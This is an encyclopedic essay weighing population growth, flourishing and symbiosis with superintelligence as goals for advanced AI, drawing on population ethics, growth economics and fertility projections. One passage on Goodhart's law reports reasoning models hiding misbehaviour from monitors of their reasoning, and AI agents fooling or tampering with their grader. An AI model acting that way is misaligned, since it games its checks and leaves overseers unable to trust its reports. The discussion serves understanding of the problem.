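# Human population growth, flourishing and symbiosis with superintelligence as win conditions for advanced AI

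## What is a win condition for advanced AI?

A win condition for advanced AI is a stated condition that, if met, would count as success in the transition to machines far more capable than people. The phrase comes from games, where the rules define in advance how to win. No such rules exist for AI. The people who build and study it mostly describe outcomes they want to avoid, and when they describe success, it is often in only a sentence or two.

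Three proposed win conditions for advanced AI have prominent supporters. The first is a human population that keeps growing. The second is flourishing, meaning a life that goes well for the person who lives it. The third is a relationship between people and superintelligent AI that leaves both better off than they would be without each other. Biologists call this mutualism, but people discussing AI more often use the looser term symbiosis.

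### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. How far is partly a matter of definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google DeepMind, sets a high threshold. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median human at most mental tasks. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one board game. Physics and the theory of computation would still limit an ASI, so it would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, and the survey does not promise that it could cure ageing or build Dyson spheres (swarms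 of solar collectors around a star). These limits matter for any win condition that involves endless growth.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people want or what is good for them. These can differ, as when a smoker wants a cigarette. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his series of essays on solving the alignment problem by defining which version of the problem he means. Under any version, engineers who could give a superintelligence whatever goals they liked would still have to choose those goals.

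Success with advanced AI can mean more than avoiding an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. "Surviving" means getting past near-term disasters such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "flourishing" means raising the quality of the future that follows. The series gives work on the two similar priority because flourishing has more at stake and fewer people working on it, but is probably harder to influence.

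Under the broad definition of existential catastrophe, a future that squanders most of humanity's potential is itself a catastrophe, which closes the gap. But to apply that definition, we still have to know what humanity's potential is, and so what a very good future would look like.

People could also reach a bad outcome without any single event going wrong. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in a personal capacity, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its human competitors can, even when those competitors have AI help. Once human involvement only slows such a business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step back. If firms across the economy do the same, people give up their leading place in commerce through a series of choices that each looked sensible. The essay concludes that without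 some idea of the long-run future they want, people may make wise decisions that lead to a result they dislike.

The usual focus on failure has the advantage that nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad. Any picture of utopia includes claims about what is good for people, which are easy to attack. But a plan that only avoids failures has to avoid every one of them, while a plan for success needs one route that works.

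Writers on AI safety forums have tried to describe such routes before, some in lists of success stories. In some stories, alignment turns out to be easy, or the developers of the first very capable system get lucky. In others, an accident frightens governments into acting, the United States and China discover that they share an interest in safety, technical work and regulation together keep the danger contained, or one huge project modelled on Apollo wins the race. Some writers added a permanent halt to AI progress, usually as a meagre kind of success. The lists are useful for working out what might reduce the danger, but nearly all the stories are about how the world gets through the transition, with little about life afterwards. Genewein and colleagues likewise call the question of how thriving humans fit into a world of superintelligences important and difficult, but leave it outside the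 scope of their survey.

### End states, thresholds and waypoints

Two people who both claim to be describing success may not be describing the same sort of thing.

An end state is the state of the world once the transition is over. *What Success Might Look Like* describes one through a woman called Alice, whose company has an AI, SuperMind, that works at a level she cannot follow. A copy of SuperMind, named Bob, looks after her and carries out her plans, in an economy full of other superintelligences that create value for humans. The fundamental condition of success is that Alice keeps meaningful control of her company, and that her society keeps meaningful control of its destiny.

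A minimum threshold is a line below which no outcome counts as success, whatever else is good about it. OpenAI sets one in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

A waypoint is an intermediate state worth reaching because good futures are attainable from it. William MacAskill calls such a state viatopia, and Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* gives a provisional list of its features, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible.

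The same condition can serve as an end state, a threshold or a waypoint, and what it requires differs in each case. As an end state, "people flourish" requires a world in which human lives go well across the board. As a threshold, it might require only that nobody's life be wretched. As a waypoint, it might require that people live well enough now to think clearly about what should come next. Population growth is harder to classify because it is a trend. A world can satisfy the condition in one century and fail it in the next, so nobody could ever declare it permanently achieved. It seems to work better as a threshold (the human population must not shrink) than as an end state, but its supporters rarely put it that way.

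### Where the three conditions come from

The idea that more people is a sign of things going well is much older than AI, and it often appears as an aside. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, for example, credits technology with feeding and housing a population that grew from one billion to eight billion in 250 years. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, gives a reason for wanting more people. He would like to see a trillion humans in the solar system because, at any given time, a thousand of them would be Mozarts and a thousand would be Einsteins. His argument rests on what exceptional people produce, so it would be much weaker if machines produced better music and physics.

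Flourishing entered the discussion partly through the AI companies. In a 2023 blog post, quoted by the economist Kaushik Basu in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society*, OpenAI's head Sam Altman wrote that he wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". He did not give a way to tell whether this had happened. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Teubner, 2026) proposes human flourishing as a primary success criterion for AI, the race to build it and the economy that comes afterwards. Teubner, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, defines flourishing as a condition in which lives, relationships, communities and their surroundings are good. He also proposes a measure called Return on Flourishing, modelled on return on investment. It measures how much a policy or an AI system adds to flourishing, compared with what would have happened without it,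 relative to the resources, risks and forgone opportunities.

Of the three win conditions, mutual benefit was the first to be hoped for from machines. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from Butler's conjecture. It also cites a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who described early artificial life-forms as symbiotic partners that relied on humans to reproduce, but already expected them to become autonomous.

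Nobody seems to have published the three conditions as a single set. People with different worries usually propose them separately. Lo and Zhao combine two of them, population growth and symbiosis, in a mathematical model where a human population and an AI population affect each other's growth. They work out when natural selection among AI systems favours behaviour that helps people. In the model, that help appears mainly as human population growth. The model doesn't track whether the additional people live well, so it leaves out flourishing.

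### Elon Musk's stated goals

Elon Musk comes closest to holding all three win conditions. He runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. He has never written the three down together, but elements of all three appear in his interviews.

Musk made the case for more people in a January 2024 conversation with the commentator Ben Shapiro, in which he described his religion, for want of a better word, as one of curiosity. As Mollman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says his religion is ‘one of curiosity’*, Musk argued that the more people expand the scope and scale of consciousness, the better they will understand the universe. He said this expansion takes more conscious beings, along with the technology to settle Mars and eventually other star systems, and concluded, "And therefore, we need more humans." This argument treats humans as a means of getting more consciousness, so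 if machines can be conscious, it supports having more machines equally well. Musk himself had said in 2022 that people should have more children and probably have digital consciousness too.

Musk first proposed symbiosis as a defence. Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises an earlier interview in which he argued that humans must merge with machines to overcome the existential threat from AI. They would do so through a brain implant, like those his company Neuralink develops, that would closely connect a person's mind to a computer.

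In February 2026, Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human intelligence would eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence, and that he found it hard to imagine humans being in charge of AI then. He thinks people can still try to give AI the right values, and he favours xAI's mission, to understand the universe. He argues that this mission implies the survival and growth of humanity, because an AI that wants to understand the universe must be curious, so it will want to know where humanity goes next and will care about humanity "continuing to expand". He named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside far more intelligent machines, as the closest thing to a non-dystopian outcome.

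Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have at least set up protected zones for them. Patel then asked why a curious AI would find humans more interesting than the other things it could make out of the same matter. Musk replied that variety counts as well as quantity. He said that wiping out humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would destroy all the information about how humanity might have developed. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, send them to the stars and leave the humans on Earth.

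Musk's reply gives a curious AI some reason not to exterminate people, but much less reason to help them multiply, because it could learn a great deal from a population of fixed size, as a naturalist can from a nature reserve. Musk conceded that these were probabilities, not certainties. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Has Changed His Mission Statement*, a hostile account of the same interview, focused on his saying that the intelligence of the future would "ideally" include the human kind, a word people don't usually use for a requirement. He also called himself very pro-human and said he wanted to make sure that people were along for the ride.

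In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published in July, Musk said that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and that AI should care about humanity and want people "to be happy and prosper". When the interviewer reminded him of his earlier remark that people might at best become pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy. He also said, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), that his real mission had always been to carry human consciousness into the far future, with Mars as a vehicle and AI now an important part. In a podcast released in October, he hoped that AI would be nice to people and, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), advocated "protopia", a future that is good without being perfect. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri,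 roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) paraphrases him as saying on 1 December that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop.

Over about three years, Musk has mentioned growth, happiness and a shared future with AI, but he has deliberately left out human control. Others in the industry would put human control first. Like Musk, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubts that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But in a November 2026 statement reported in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he urged the industry to leave its default path and aim for a future in which all humans have greater agency.

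### Four tests, and Goodhart's law

Slogans like these are hard to compare until someone asks the same things of each. Four questions do most of the work:

- Can anyone state the condition precisely enough that two people looking at the same world would agree on whether it holds?
- Can the world meet it, given physics, biology and the way people behave?
- Could a world that the condition's own supporters would reject meet it too?
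- Can people living in that world check whether it holds?

A win condition can be precise, achievable and checkable, and still be useless. *The Superorganism Model for Aligning AI* gives the example of people who set an AI the goal of making sure that everyone is safe, after which it locks them in padded rooms in straitjackets. A statistician could state that goal fairly precisely, as a rate of death and injury below some figure. A capable system could probably achieve it, and hospital records would be enough to check. In another example, people ask an AI to protect biodiversity, and it introduces a drug that causes infertility and leaves only a handful of humans alive. Requiring the human population to keep growing would have ruled out that outcome, which is part of the appeal of a headcount, but it would not obviously have ruled out the padded rooms.

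Supporters also disagree on the third question. Musk sounds fairly relaxed about humans living like pet Labradors, but many people who want humans to be happy would regard that life as a defeat.

Goodhart's law underlies the third and fourth questions. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a city wants better buses and starts to pay the bus company for punctuality. Late buses had been a reasonable sign of a badly run service, but now a driver who is behind schedule has a reason to skip stops, so buses run on time by leaving passengers behind. The punctuality figures are accurate, but the city can no longer use them to judge whether its residents can get to work.

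AI systems already behave like the bus drivers. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. They also cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

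How much this threatens a win condition depends on how people use the condition. A historian judging whether people flourished can use a rough measure, provided nobody was trying to raise it. A company that trains a powerful system to raise the same measure needs one with no loopholes, and probably no such measure exists. Teubner presents Return on Flourishing as a tool for accounting and decisions, and explicitly not as a ready-made reward function for machines. This limit is sensible but may be hard to keep. Once a government or firm allocates money based on a number, the people and machines that depend on the money have an incentive to raise the number, even in ways that don't improve flourishing.

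## Is a larger human population a better outcome?

Of the three proposed win conditions, a growing human population is the easiest to measure, because governments already count people. The reasons for wanting one are less obvious. One possible reason is that extra lives are good in themselves, provided they go well. Another is that people produce things that benefit everyone else, such as vaccines and music. Musk and Bezos mostly give the second reason, which, unlike the first, becomes weaker if machines can produce those things too.

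### What an extra life adds

Population axiology is the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, treats an outcome as a whole history of the world, so the relevant number is how many people ever live, not how many are alive in a given year. A population can be large in this sense without growing. A population that doubles every century and dies out after five centuries contains far fewer people than one that stays at 8 billion for a million years.

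The main views differ in how they get from individual lives to a ranking:

- On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing.
- On the average view, the better outcome is the one with the higher wellbeing per person.
- On a critical-level view, a fixed amount comes off each person's wellbeing before the adding up, so an extra life improves the world only if it goes better than that level.
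- On person-affecting views, what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, and the happiness of a possible person is no reason to create them.

Suppose wellbeing is measured on a scale where lives above zero are worth living, 80 is excellent and 1 is barely worthwhile. One world has 10 billion people at 80, and another has 1,000 billion people at 1.

| View | 10 billion people at 80 | 1,000 billion people at 1 | Better world |
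|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | The larger |
| Average | 80 | 1 | The smaller |
| Critical level of 5 | 750 billion | −4,000 billion | The smaller |
| Person-affecting | No score | No score | Depends on who exists in each |

On person-affecting views, the ranking depends on whether the same people exist in both worlds, which the table doesn't show. If the 10 billion people in the smaller world also exist in the larger one, their welfare is 1 there instead of 80, and the other 990 billion lives don't make up for that loss, so the smaller world is better. If the two worlds have nobody in common, neither is worse for anyone, and the larger may be just as acceptable.

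*Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, counts variable value theories as a fifth family. These theories multiply average wellbeing by a number that rises with population but levels off. They resemble the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones, so adding a person matters a lot when there are ten people and hardly at all when there are a hundred billion.

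Bezos hopes for a trillion people, presumably with a welfare level of 80 each. On the total view, that would be a hundred times as good as 10 billion people at the same level. The two outcomes would be equally good on the average view, so settling the solar system would not have improved the outcome.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total view's ranking of the two worlds is an example of what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. As he stated it in 1984, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living".

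Many people reject the total view for this reason, but the alternatives have problems too. If 10 billion people have a welfare level of 80, adding another 10 billion with decent lives at 40 lowers the average to 60. Adding 1 billion people at minus 10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 72. The average view therefore implies that it is better to add the 1 billion miserable people than the 10 billion with decent lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

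Critical-level views lead to it too. With the level at 5, adding 10 billion people at 4 takes 10 billion off the total, while adding 1 billion people at minus 4 takes off only 9 billion. These views also don't fully escape Parfit's problem, since anything over 750 billion people at 6 would count as better than the 10 billion at 80. Raising the level makes that result easier to accept, because people just above it then have fairly good lives. But it also means more people who are glad to be alive count as making the world worse.

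The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that avoids both conclusions. It counts the best-off person in full, the next a little less, and so on. Greaves illustrates a problem with it using two people, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob leaves both at 60, which the formula counts as making the world worse. Sider did not believe the formula and offered it only as a counterexample.

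No amount of ingenuity will produce a formula without some such cost. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of the following conditions, other things being equal:

- If two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
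- Making one person slightly better off is not worth it if enough other people go from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones.
- Taking a little from one well-off person makes things no worse if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level as that person.
- There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of those there are.
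- Whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely worthwhile ones.

The proof applies the second and third conditions repeatedly, until small trades add up to huge ones that contradict the other conditions. The total view fails the last condition. It ranks 10 billion people with welfare of 80 below 10 billion people at minus 80 plus 1,601 billion people at 1, because the totals are 800 billion and 801 billion. The average view and critical-level views fail the fourth condition.

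Earlier theorems required a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and some philosophers answered that they were happy to accept it. Arrhenius chose the last condition because it is much harder to accept those 10 billion people in agony.

Another response to the theorem is to reject one of the other conditions. Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making well-off people better off can compensate for someone else's misery, which he thinks is immoral. The second condition makes that assumption, since the one person in it may be suffering badly. People who give suffering this kind of priority can reject that condition, so the theorem need not trouble them. They will also probably not want a larger population if it means more people in misery.

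*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They add that we have no reason to doubt ethics as a whole just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties may be decisive. They take no position on the total view or on any population policy.

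The signatories disagree about why a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Some think that intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, or that people hear "barely worth living" and picture a bad life. Some argue that the enormous population could never exist, so the conclusion has no bearing on real decisions. This last argument is weaker in discussions of advanced AI, where people propose populations of a trillion or more. Parfit came to think his earlier reasoning was mistaken, because an implausible conclusion is not enough to defeat a strong argument. The statement removes the best-known reason for dismissing the total view without giving a reason to accept it.

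### Happy lives and miserable ones

Many people object to this arithmetic because they feel that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a couple does not make the world worse by deciding against having a child who would have been happy.

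Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create people who would be miserable. If a couple know that their child would live in constant agony, they have a strong reason not to have the child. Philosophers use the term "procreation asymmetry" for the view that a possible person's misery counts against creating them, but their happiness doesn't count in favour.

The view that adding a happy child makes the world neither better nor worse is hard to turn into a consistent ranking. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with wellbeing 20, or the same child with wellbeing 60. On this view, both worlds with the child seem to be exactly as good as the world without, and therefore as good as each other, even though the child is better off at 60. To avoid this problem, a defender of neutrality has to say that the world with a child and the world without can't be compared precisely, which makes it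 harder to say anything about population policy.

The asymmetry also affects how bad human extinction would be, a connection Mogensen discusses in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Any long future will contain some wretched lives. If those lives count against the future and happy lives count for nothing, every extra century makes things worse. A defender of the asymmetry can soften this by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones but never add positive value beyond that. Even then, population growth would at best be neutral.

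### Astronomical waste

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the most ambitious argument for a large population, starting from the unused energy of stars. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10^13. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling it is delayed. If computers built around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

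Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (1% of a billion years is 10 million).

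By the same reasoning, it matters very little on the total view whether there are 8 billion or 12 billion people in 2150, unless the difference changes the odds that civilisation survives and spreads. Bostrom's larger figure is for simulated people, so if such minds count, the total view gives no special reason to prefer biological humans, who need far more room.

People with person-affecting views reach a different answer. Bostrom notes that if nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. If new technology might let some people alive today live for an enormously long time, they have a reason to hurry its development, since they could die of old age while others are being careful. Neither case gives people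 with these views a reason to want a larger population.

Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* considers someone who is unsure which view is right and weighs each by how likely it is to be right. As the number of lives at stake grows, this person will increasingly choose whatever the total and critical-level views favour, even if they think both are probably wrong. This happens because the stakes on those views grow with every extra life, while average wellbeing can change only by a limited amount. The result may be a reason to care about large populations, or a reason to distrust a method that always favours the view with the biggest numbers. Either way, the argument doesn't settle the two-world example, where the total view and a critical-level view disagree.

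Even the average view can support growth if the average includes everyone who has ever lived. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that, when there is a large enough background population that nobody can affect, many views of this type rank outcomes the same way as some additive view, which sums the value of each life. Suppose N people have already lived, with average wellbeing b, and n more people will live, with average wellbeing w. The average changes by n(w − b) ÷ (N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is roughly n(w − b) divided by a constant, so the average view approximates a critical-level view with the level at b. About four-fifths of the people who have ever lived were born before 1800, most of them into poverty by modern standards. If their lives went worse than a typical life does now, extra people today make the world better on the average view.

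### If ideas come from people

The clearest case for people as producers comes from the economics of growth. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a sandwich, so a larger population can produce more ideas without leaving each person a smaller share. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) examines what this means when the population shrinks.

In a simple version of his model, income per person equals A, the stock of knowledge, and N is the number of people. Knowledge grows at this rate:

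growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

Here α sets how productive research is, λ allows for people duplicating each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones uses an estimate of about 3 for β when λ is 1. At those values, each doubling of knowledge requires eight times as many people to keep the same growth rate.

If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person can grow by about a third of a per cent a year indefinitely. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, fewer and fewer people look for ideas that are increasingly hard to find. Income per person that was growing by 1% a year at the start then levels off at about 1.6 times its initial level, or about 1.9 times with Jones's other set of estimates. Even if ideas never get harder to find, it levels off at about 2.7 times its initial level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet,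 in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

A constant population falls in between, and this case matters most for a win condition. In the model, its income rises without limit, but ever more slowly. With β at 3 and the same starting point, income would be 59% higher after a century and about three times as high after a thousand years. So the model supports a growing population only if the goal is steady exponential growth. For living standards to keep rising, it is enough that the population doesn't shrink for ever.

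In Jones's model, parents have fewer children than would be best for everyone because they don't take into account the ideas their children might give the rest of the world. A government could correct this with subsidies, but if it waits too long, there is so much knowledge per person and so little growth left that extra children add almost nothing through their ideas. In his main example, this happens when productivity growth falls to about 0.1% a year, after which even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet. "Best" here means best for families who care about how many descendants they have, so the result depends on that preference as well as on ideas.

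The number of researchers can grow for a while without a larger population. The For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes another paper in which Jones suggests that the world has missed many potential Einsteins because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. Some of Bezos's thousand Einsteins could therefore come from the present population. But this source of growth is temporary, because a country that has already opened its universities to women can't repeat the gain.

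AI is a bigger challenge to the argument. Jones allows in one sentence that AI might produce enough ideas for living standards to keep rising while the population falls. AI systems now do original research, so this exception deserves more attention than it got in 2022. Suppose N in the equation counts artificial researchers as well as human ones. If the artificial ones multiply fast enough, knowledge keeps growing even if the human population shrinks toward zero. Income per person depends only on knowledge, so the remaining people keep getting richer.

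The remaining argument depends on whether research has steps that only humans can do. If it does, those steps will limit progress as everything else speeds up, so the number of people able to do them will matter a great deal. Even if it doesn't, people are still valuable to each other as friends, spouses and neighbours, which is a good reason to want a community of a decent size but seems a weak reason to want a trillion people instead of ten billion.

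### Stabilisation or a smaller world

The most prominent recent case against a shrinking population is *After the Spike* (2025), by the University of Texas economists Spears and Geruso. They argue for stabilisation, meaning only that the population should not keep falling forever, which is a much more modest goal than Musk's or Bezos's. They decline to name an ideal size. They expect the population to peak at around 10 billion this century, and calculate that it could fall below 2 billion within three hundred years of the peak if the whole world had the recent American birth rate of 1.6 children for every two adults.

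*After the Spike* argues, as Jones does, that progress comes from people. According to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from “After the Spike”* (2025), the book's case is that depopulation threatens both technological and social progress. One of its examples is India, which experts once feared overpopulation would ruin, and where people now live longer, healthier and richer lives than ever. This is good evidence that a growing population doesn't prevent progress, but weaker evidence that it causes it. The book also asks readers to consider whether it is better for more good lives to happen, so its case doesn't rest on progress alone. It rejects any form of coercion and calls for societies to make parenting easier.

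Spears and Geruso mention AI among the surprises that they doubt would prevent depopulation. This addresses the expectation that AI will raise birth rates, but not the worry that AI could make a large population unnecessary for progress. If AI does that, their case depends more on their moral argument.

Campaigners for a smaller population dispute the economic argument even without AI. *After the Spike*, a response from the British campaign group Population Matters, lists as a myth the claim that innovation depends on the number of people. On a charitable reading, the point is that a child who never goes to school is unlikely to become a researcher, so education may matter more than births. Jones's model leaves this out. But the objection concerns the next few generations, and the number of people matters again once everyone who could do research is doing it.

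The environmental case for a smaller population is that, with the same technology and standard of living, fewer people use less land, water and energy, and leave more room for other species. In *Population collapse?*, written for the American group Population Connection, Nater (2025) rejects the claim that easing population pressure brings no benefit. Spears and Geruso argue, however, that a lower birth rate would come too late to contribute much to cutting emissions. Emissions have to fall in the next few decades, and the population will follow much the same path over that period whether or not it eventually stabilises.

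That seems right about the climate but is less convincing about damage that builds up over centuries, such as the loss of forests. On that timescale the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Spears and Geruso would count a population that fell to 3 billion and stayed there as stabilisation, and it would give the environmentalists much of what they want.

### Which views support growth

The total view supports population growth as a goal, as long as the new people have lives worth living and existing people don't lose more than the new people gain. A critical-level view supports adding only people whose wellbeing is above a set level. If that level is 5, growth to 1,000 billion people at wellbeing 1 would be a catastrophe. People who hold either view should still give up decades of growth for a slightly better chance of humanity's survival, and they have no reason to care whether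 the population grows steadily or all at once.

Jones's model and Spears and Geruso's book give good reasons to avoid endless population decline. They don't show that the population must keep growing, unless the aim is exponential growth in income.

Person-affecting views support neither goal, except where a change in population helps or harms people who will exist anyway, for instance by leaving too few workers to look after the old. With the asymmetry added, they may favour a smaller population. The average view supports neither goal in general, though it favours adding people whose lives will be better than the all-time average. The environmental argument favours a temporary decline and is compatible with a stable population afterwards.

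The claim that the human population must not shrink forever has wider support than the claim that it must keep growing, because people who disagree about the value of extra lives can still agree that progress needs people. If AI takes over research, that reason will no longer apply, and the case for even a stable population will rest mostly on whether it is good for more people to live, which they still dispute.

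## Can the human population grow forever?

The human population is still growing, but it will probably peak this century. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The UN Population Division's latest projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, show a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slow fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

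The main reason is that the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, has fallen. It was about 5 in 1950 and 3.3 in 1990, and is now around 2.2. Replacement fertility, at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 where few people die young. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that the world will fall below replacement around 2050. The population can keep growing for decades afterwards, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum.

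The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes their August 2026 paper, which puts fertility this year at no more than 2.19 children per woman. They put replacement for the world as a whole at 2.20, partly because more children die young in poor countries. They acknowledge that a gap this small is subject to measurement error. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that fertility probably fell below replacement in 2023.

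*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue, which is close to the UN's low scenario. The US Census Bureau's projection is higher, at up to 10.23 billion people by 2060, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026). The UN has cut its projection for 2100 by about a billion since 2015, so the earlier peak seems at least as plausible as the official one.

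### Shrinking generations

If fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman, each generation will be 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.71, times the size of the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to about 0.3 billion. Population momentum would delay the fall by some decades, but from then on the population would halve about every two generations.

Geruso and Spears point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that even if fertility stops falling, the population will keep shrinking for as long as the rate stays below two children for every two adults.

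The same arithmetic limits how many people will ever live. At about 132 million births a year, a thirty-year generation contains roughly 4 billion people. If each later generation is 0.71 times the size of the one before, the total is 4 + 2.9 + 2.0 and so on, which stays below 14 billion. More than 100 billion people have already lived, so the great majority of people who will ever exist would already have been born.

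### A world without ageing

AI might change this by ending ageing. To take the most favourable case, suppose that nobody dies of anything, and that women still have 1.5 children each. Half the population are women, so each person has 0.75 children on average. Call this number r. A starting generation of 1,000 people has 750 children, about 563 grandchildren and 422 great-grandchildren, and all of them stay alive. If the starting generation has N people, the total approaches

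N + rN + r²N + … = N ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.75, the population levels off at four times the size of the starting generation. If none of the 8.3 billion people alive today had had children yet, it would level off at about 33 billion. The real figure would be lower, because many of them have already had their children.

The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. At exactly 1, every generation adds another N people, so growth is linear, and above 1 it is exponential. Abolishing death therefore lowers the fertility rate needed for endless growth only from about 2.1 to about 2.

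Accidents would make even the plateau temporary. Suppose ageless people have a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, which gives them an average lifespan of about 2,000 years. The population grows for a few centuries as before, but births eventually fall almost to zero, and from then on the population halves about every 1,400 years.

Ovarian ageing may affect population growth more than death does. The figure of 1.5 children is a lifetime total for women who can have children for about thirty years. If medicine removed that limit, a couple might raise a child, wait a century and raise another. If every couple had one child per century indefinitely, the population would grow by nearly 0.5% a year, even though hardly anyone would have a young child at any given time. Nobody knows whether people would want to do this, because someone who stops at two today may be tired of raising children or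 may have run out of time.

### Inherited fertility

Low fertility may also correct itself. If people who have large families tend to have children who do the same, such families will make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the UN's projection method. They drew on twin and family studies in low-fertility countries, which mostly estimate that genes account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how many children people have.

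The UN's model assumes that once a country has moved from large families to small ones, its fertility fluctuates around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that geneticists use for inherited traits:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the heritability of fertility, which they set at 0.3, and θ is the average family size as the children experience it. θ is larger than f because a family with six children counts six times and a childless couple doesn't count at all. With the spread of family sizes they assumed, θ always equals f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation. A country at 1.8 would be back at 2.1 within about thirty years.

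In their median projection, world fertility is 2.21 at the end of this century instead of 1.82, and the population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They put the chance that the population stabilises this century at less than 5%.

Under the equation, fertility in a low-fertility country rises without limit. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that fertility in developed countries has fallen over the past half century. World fertility is already about as low as Collins and Page expected for the late 2090s.

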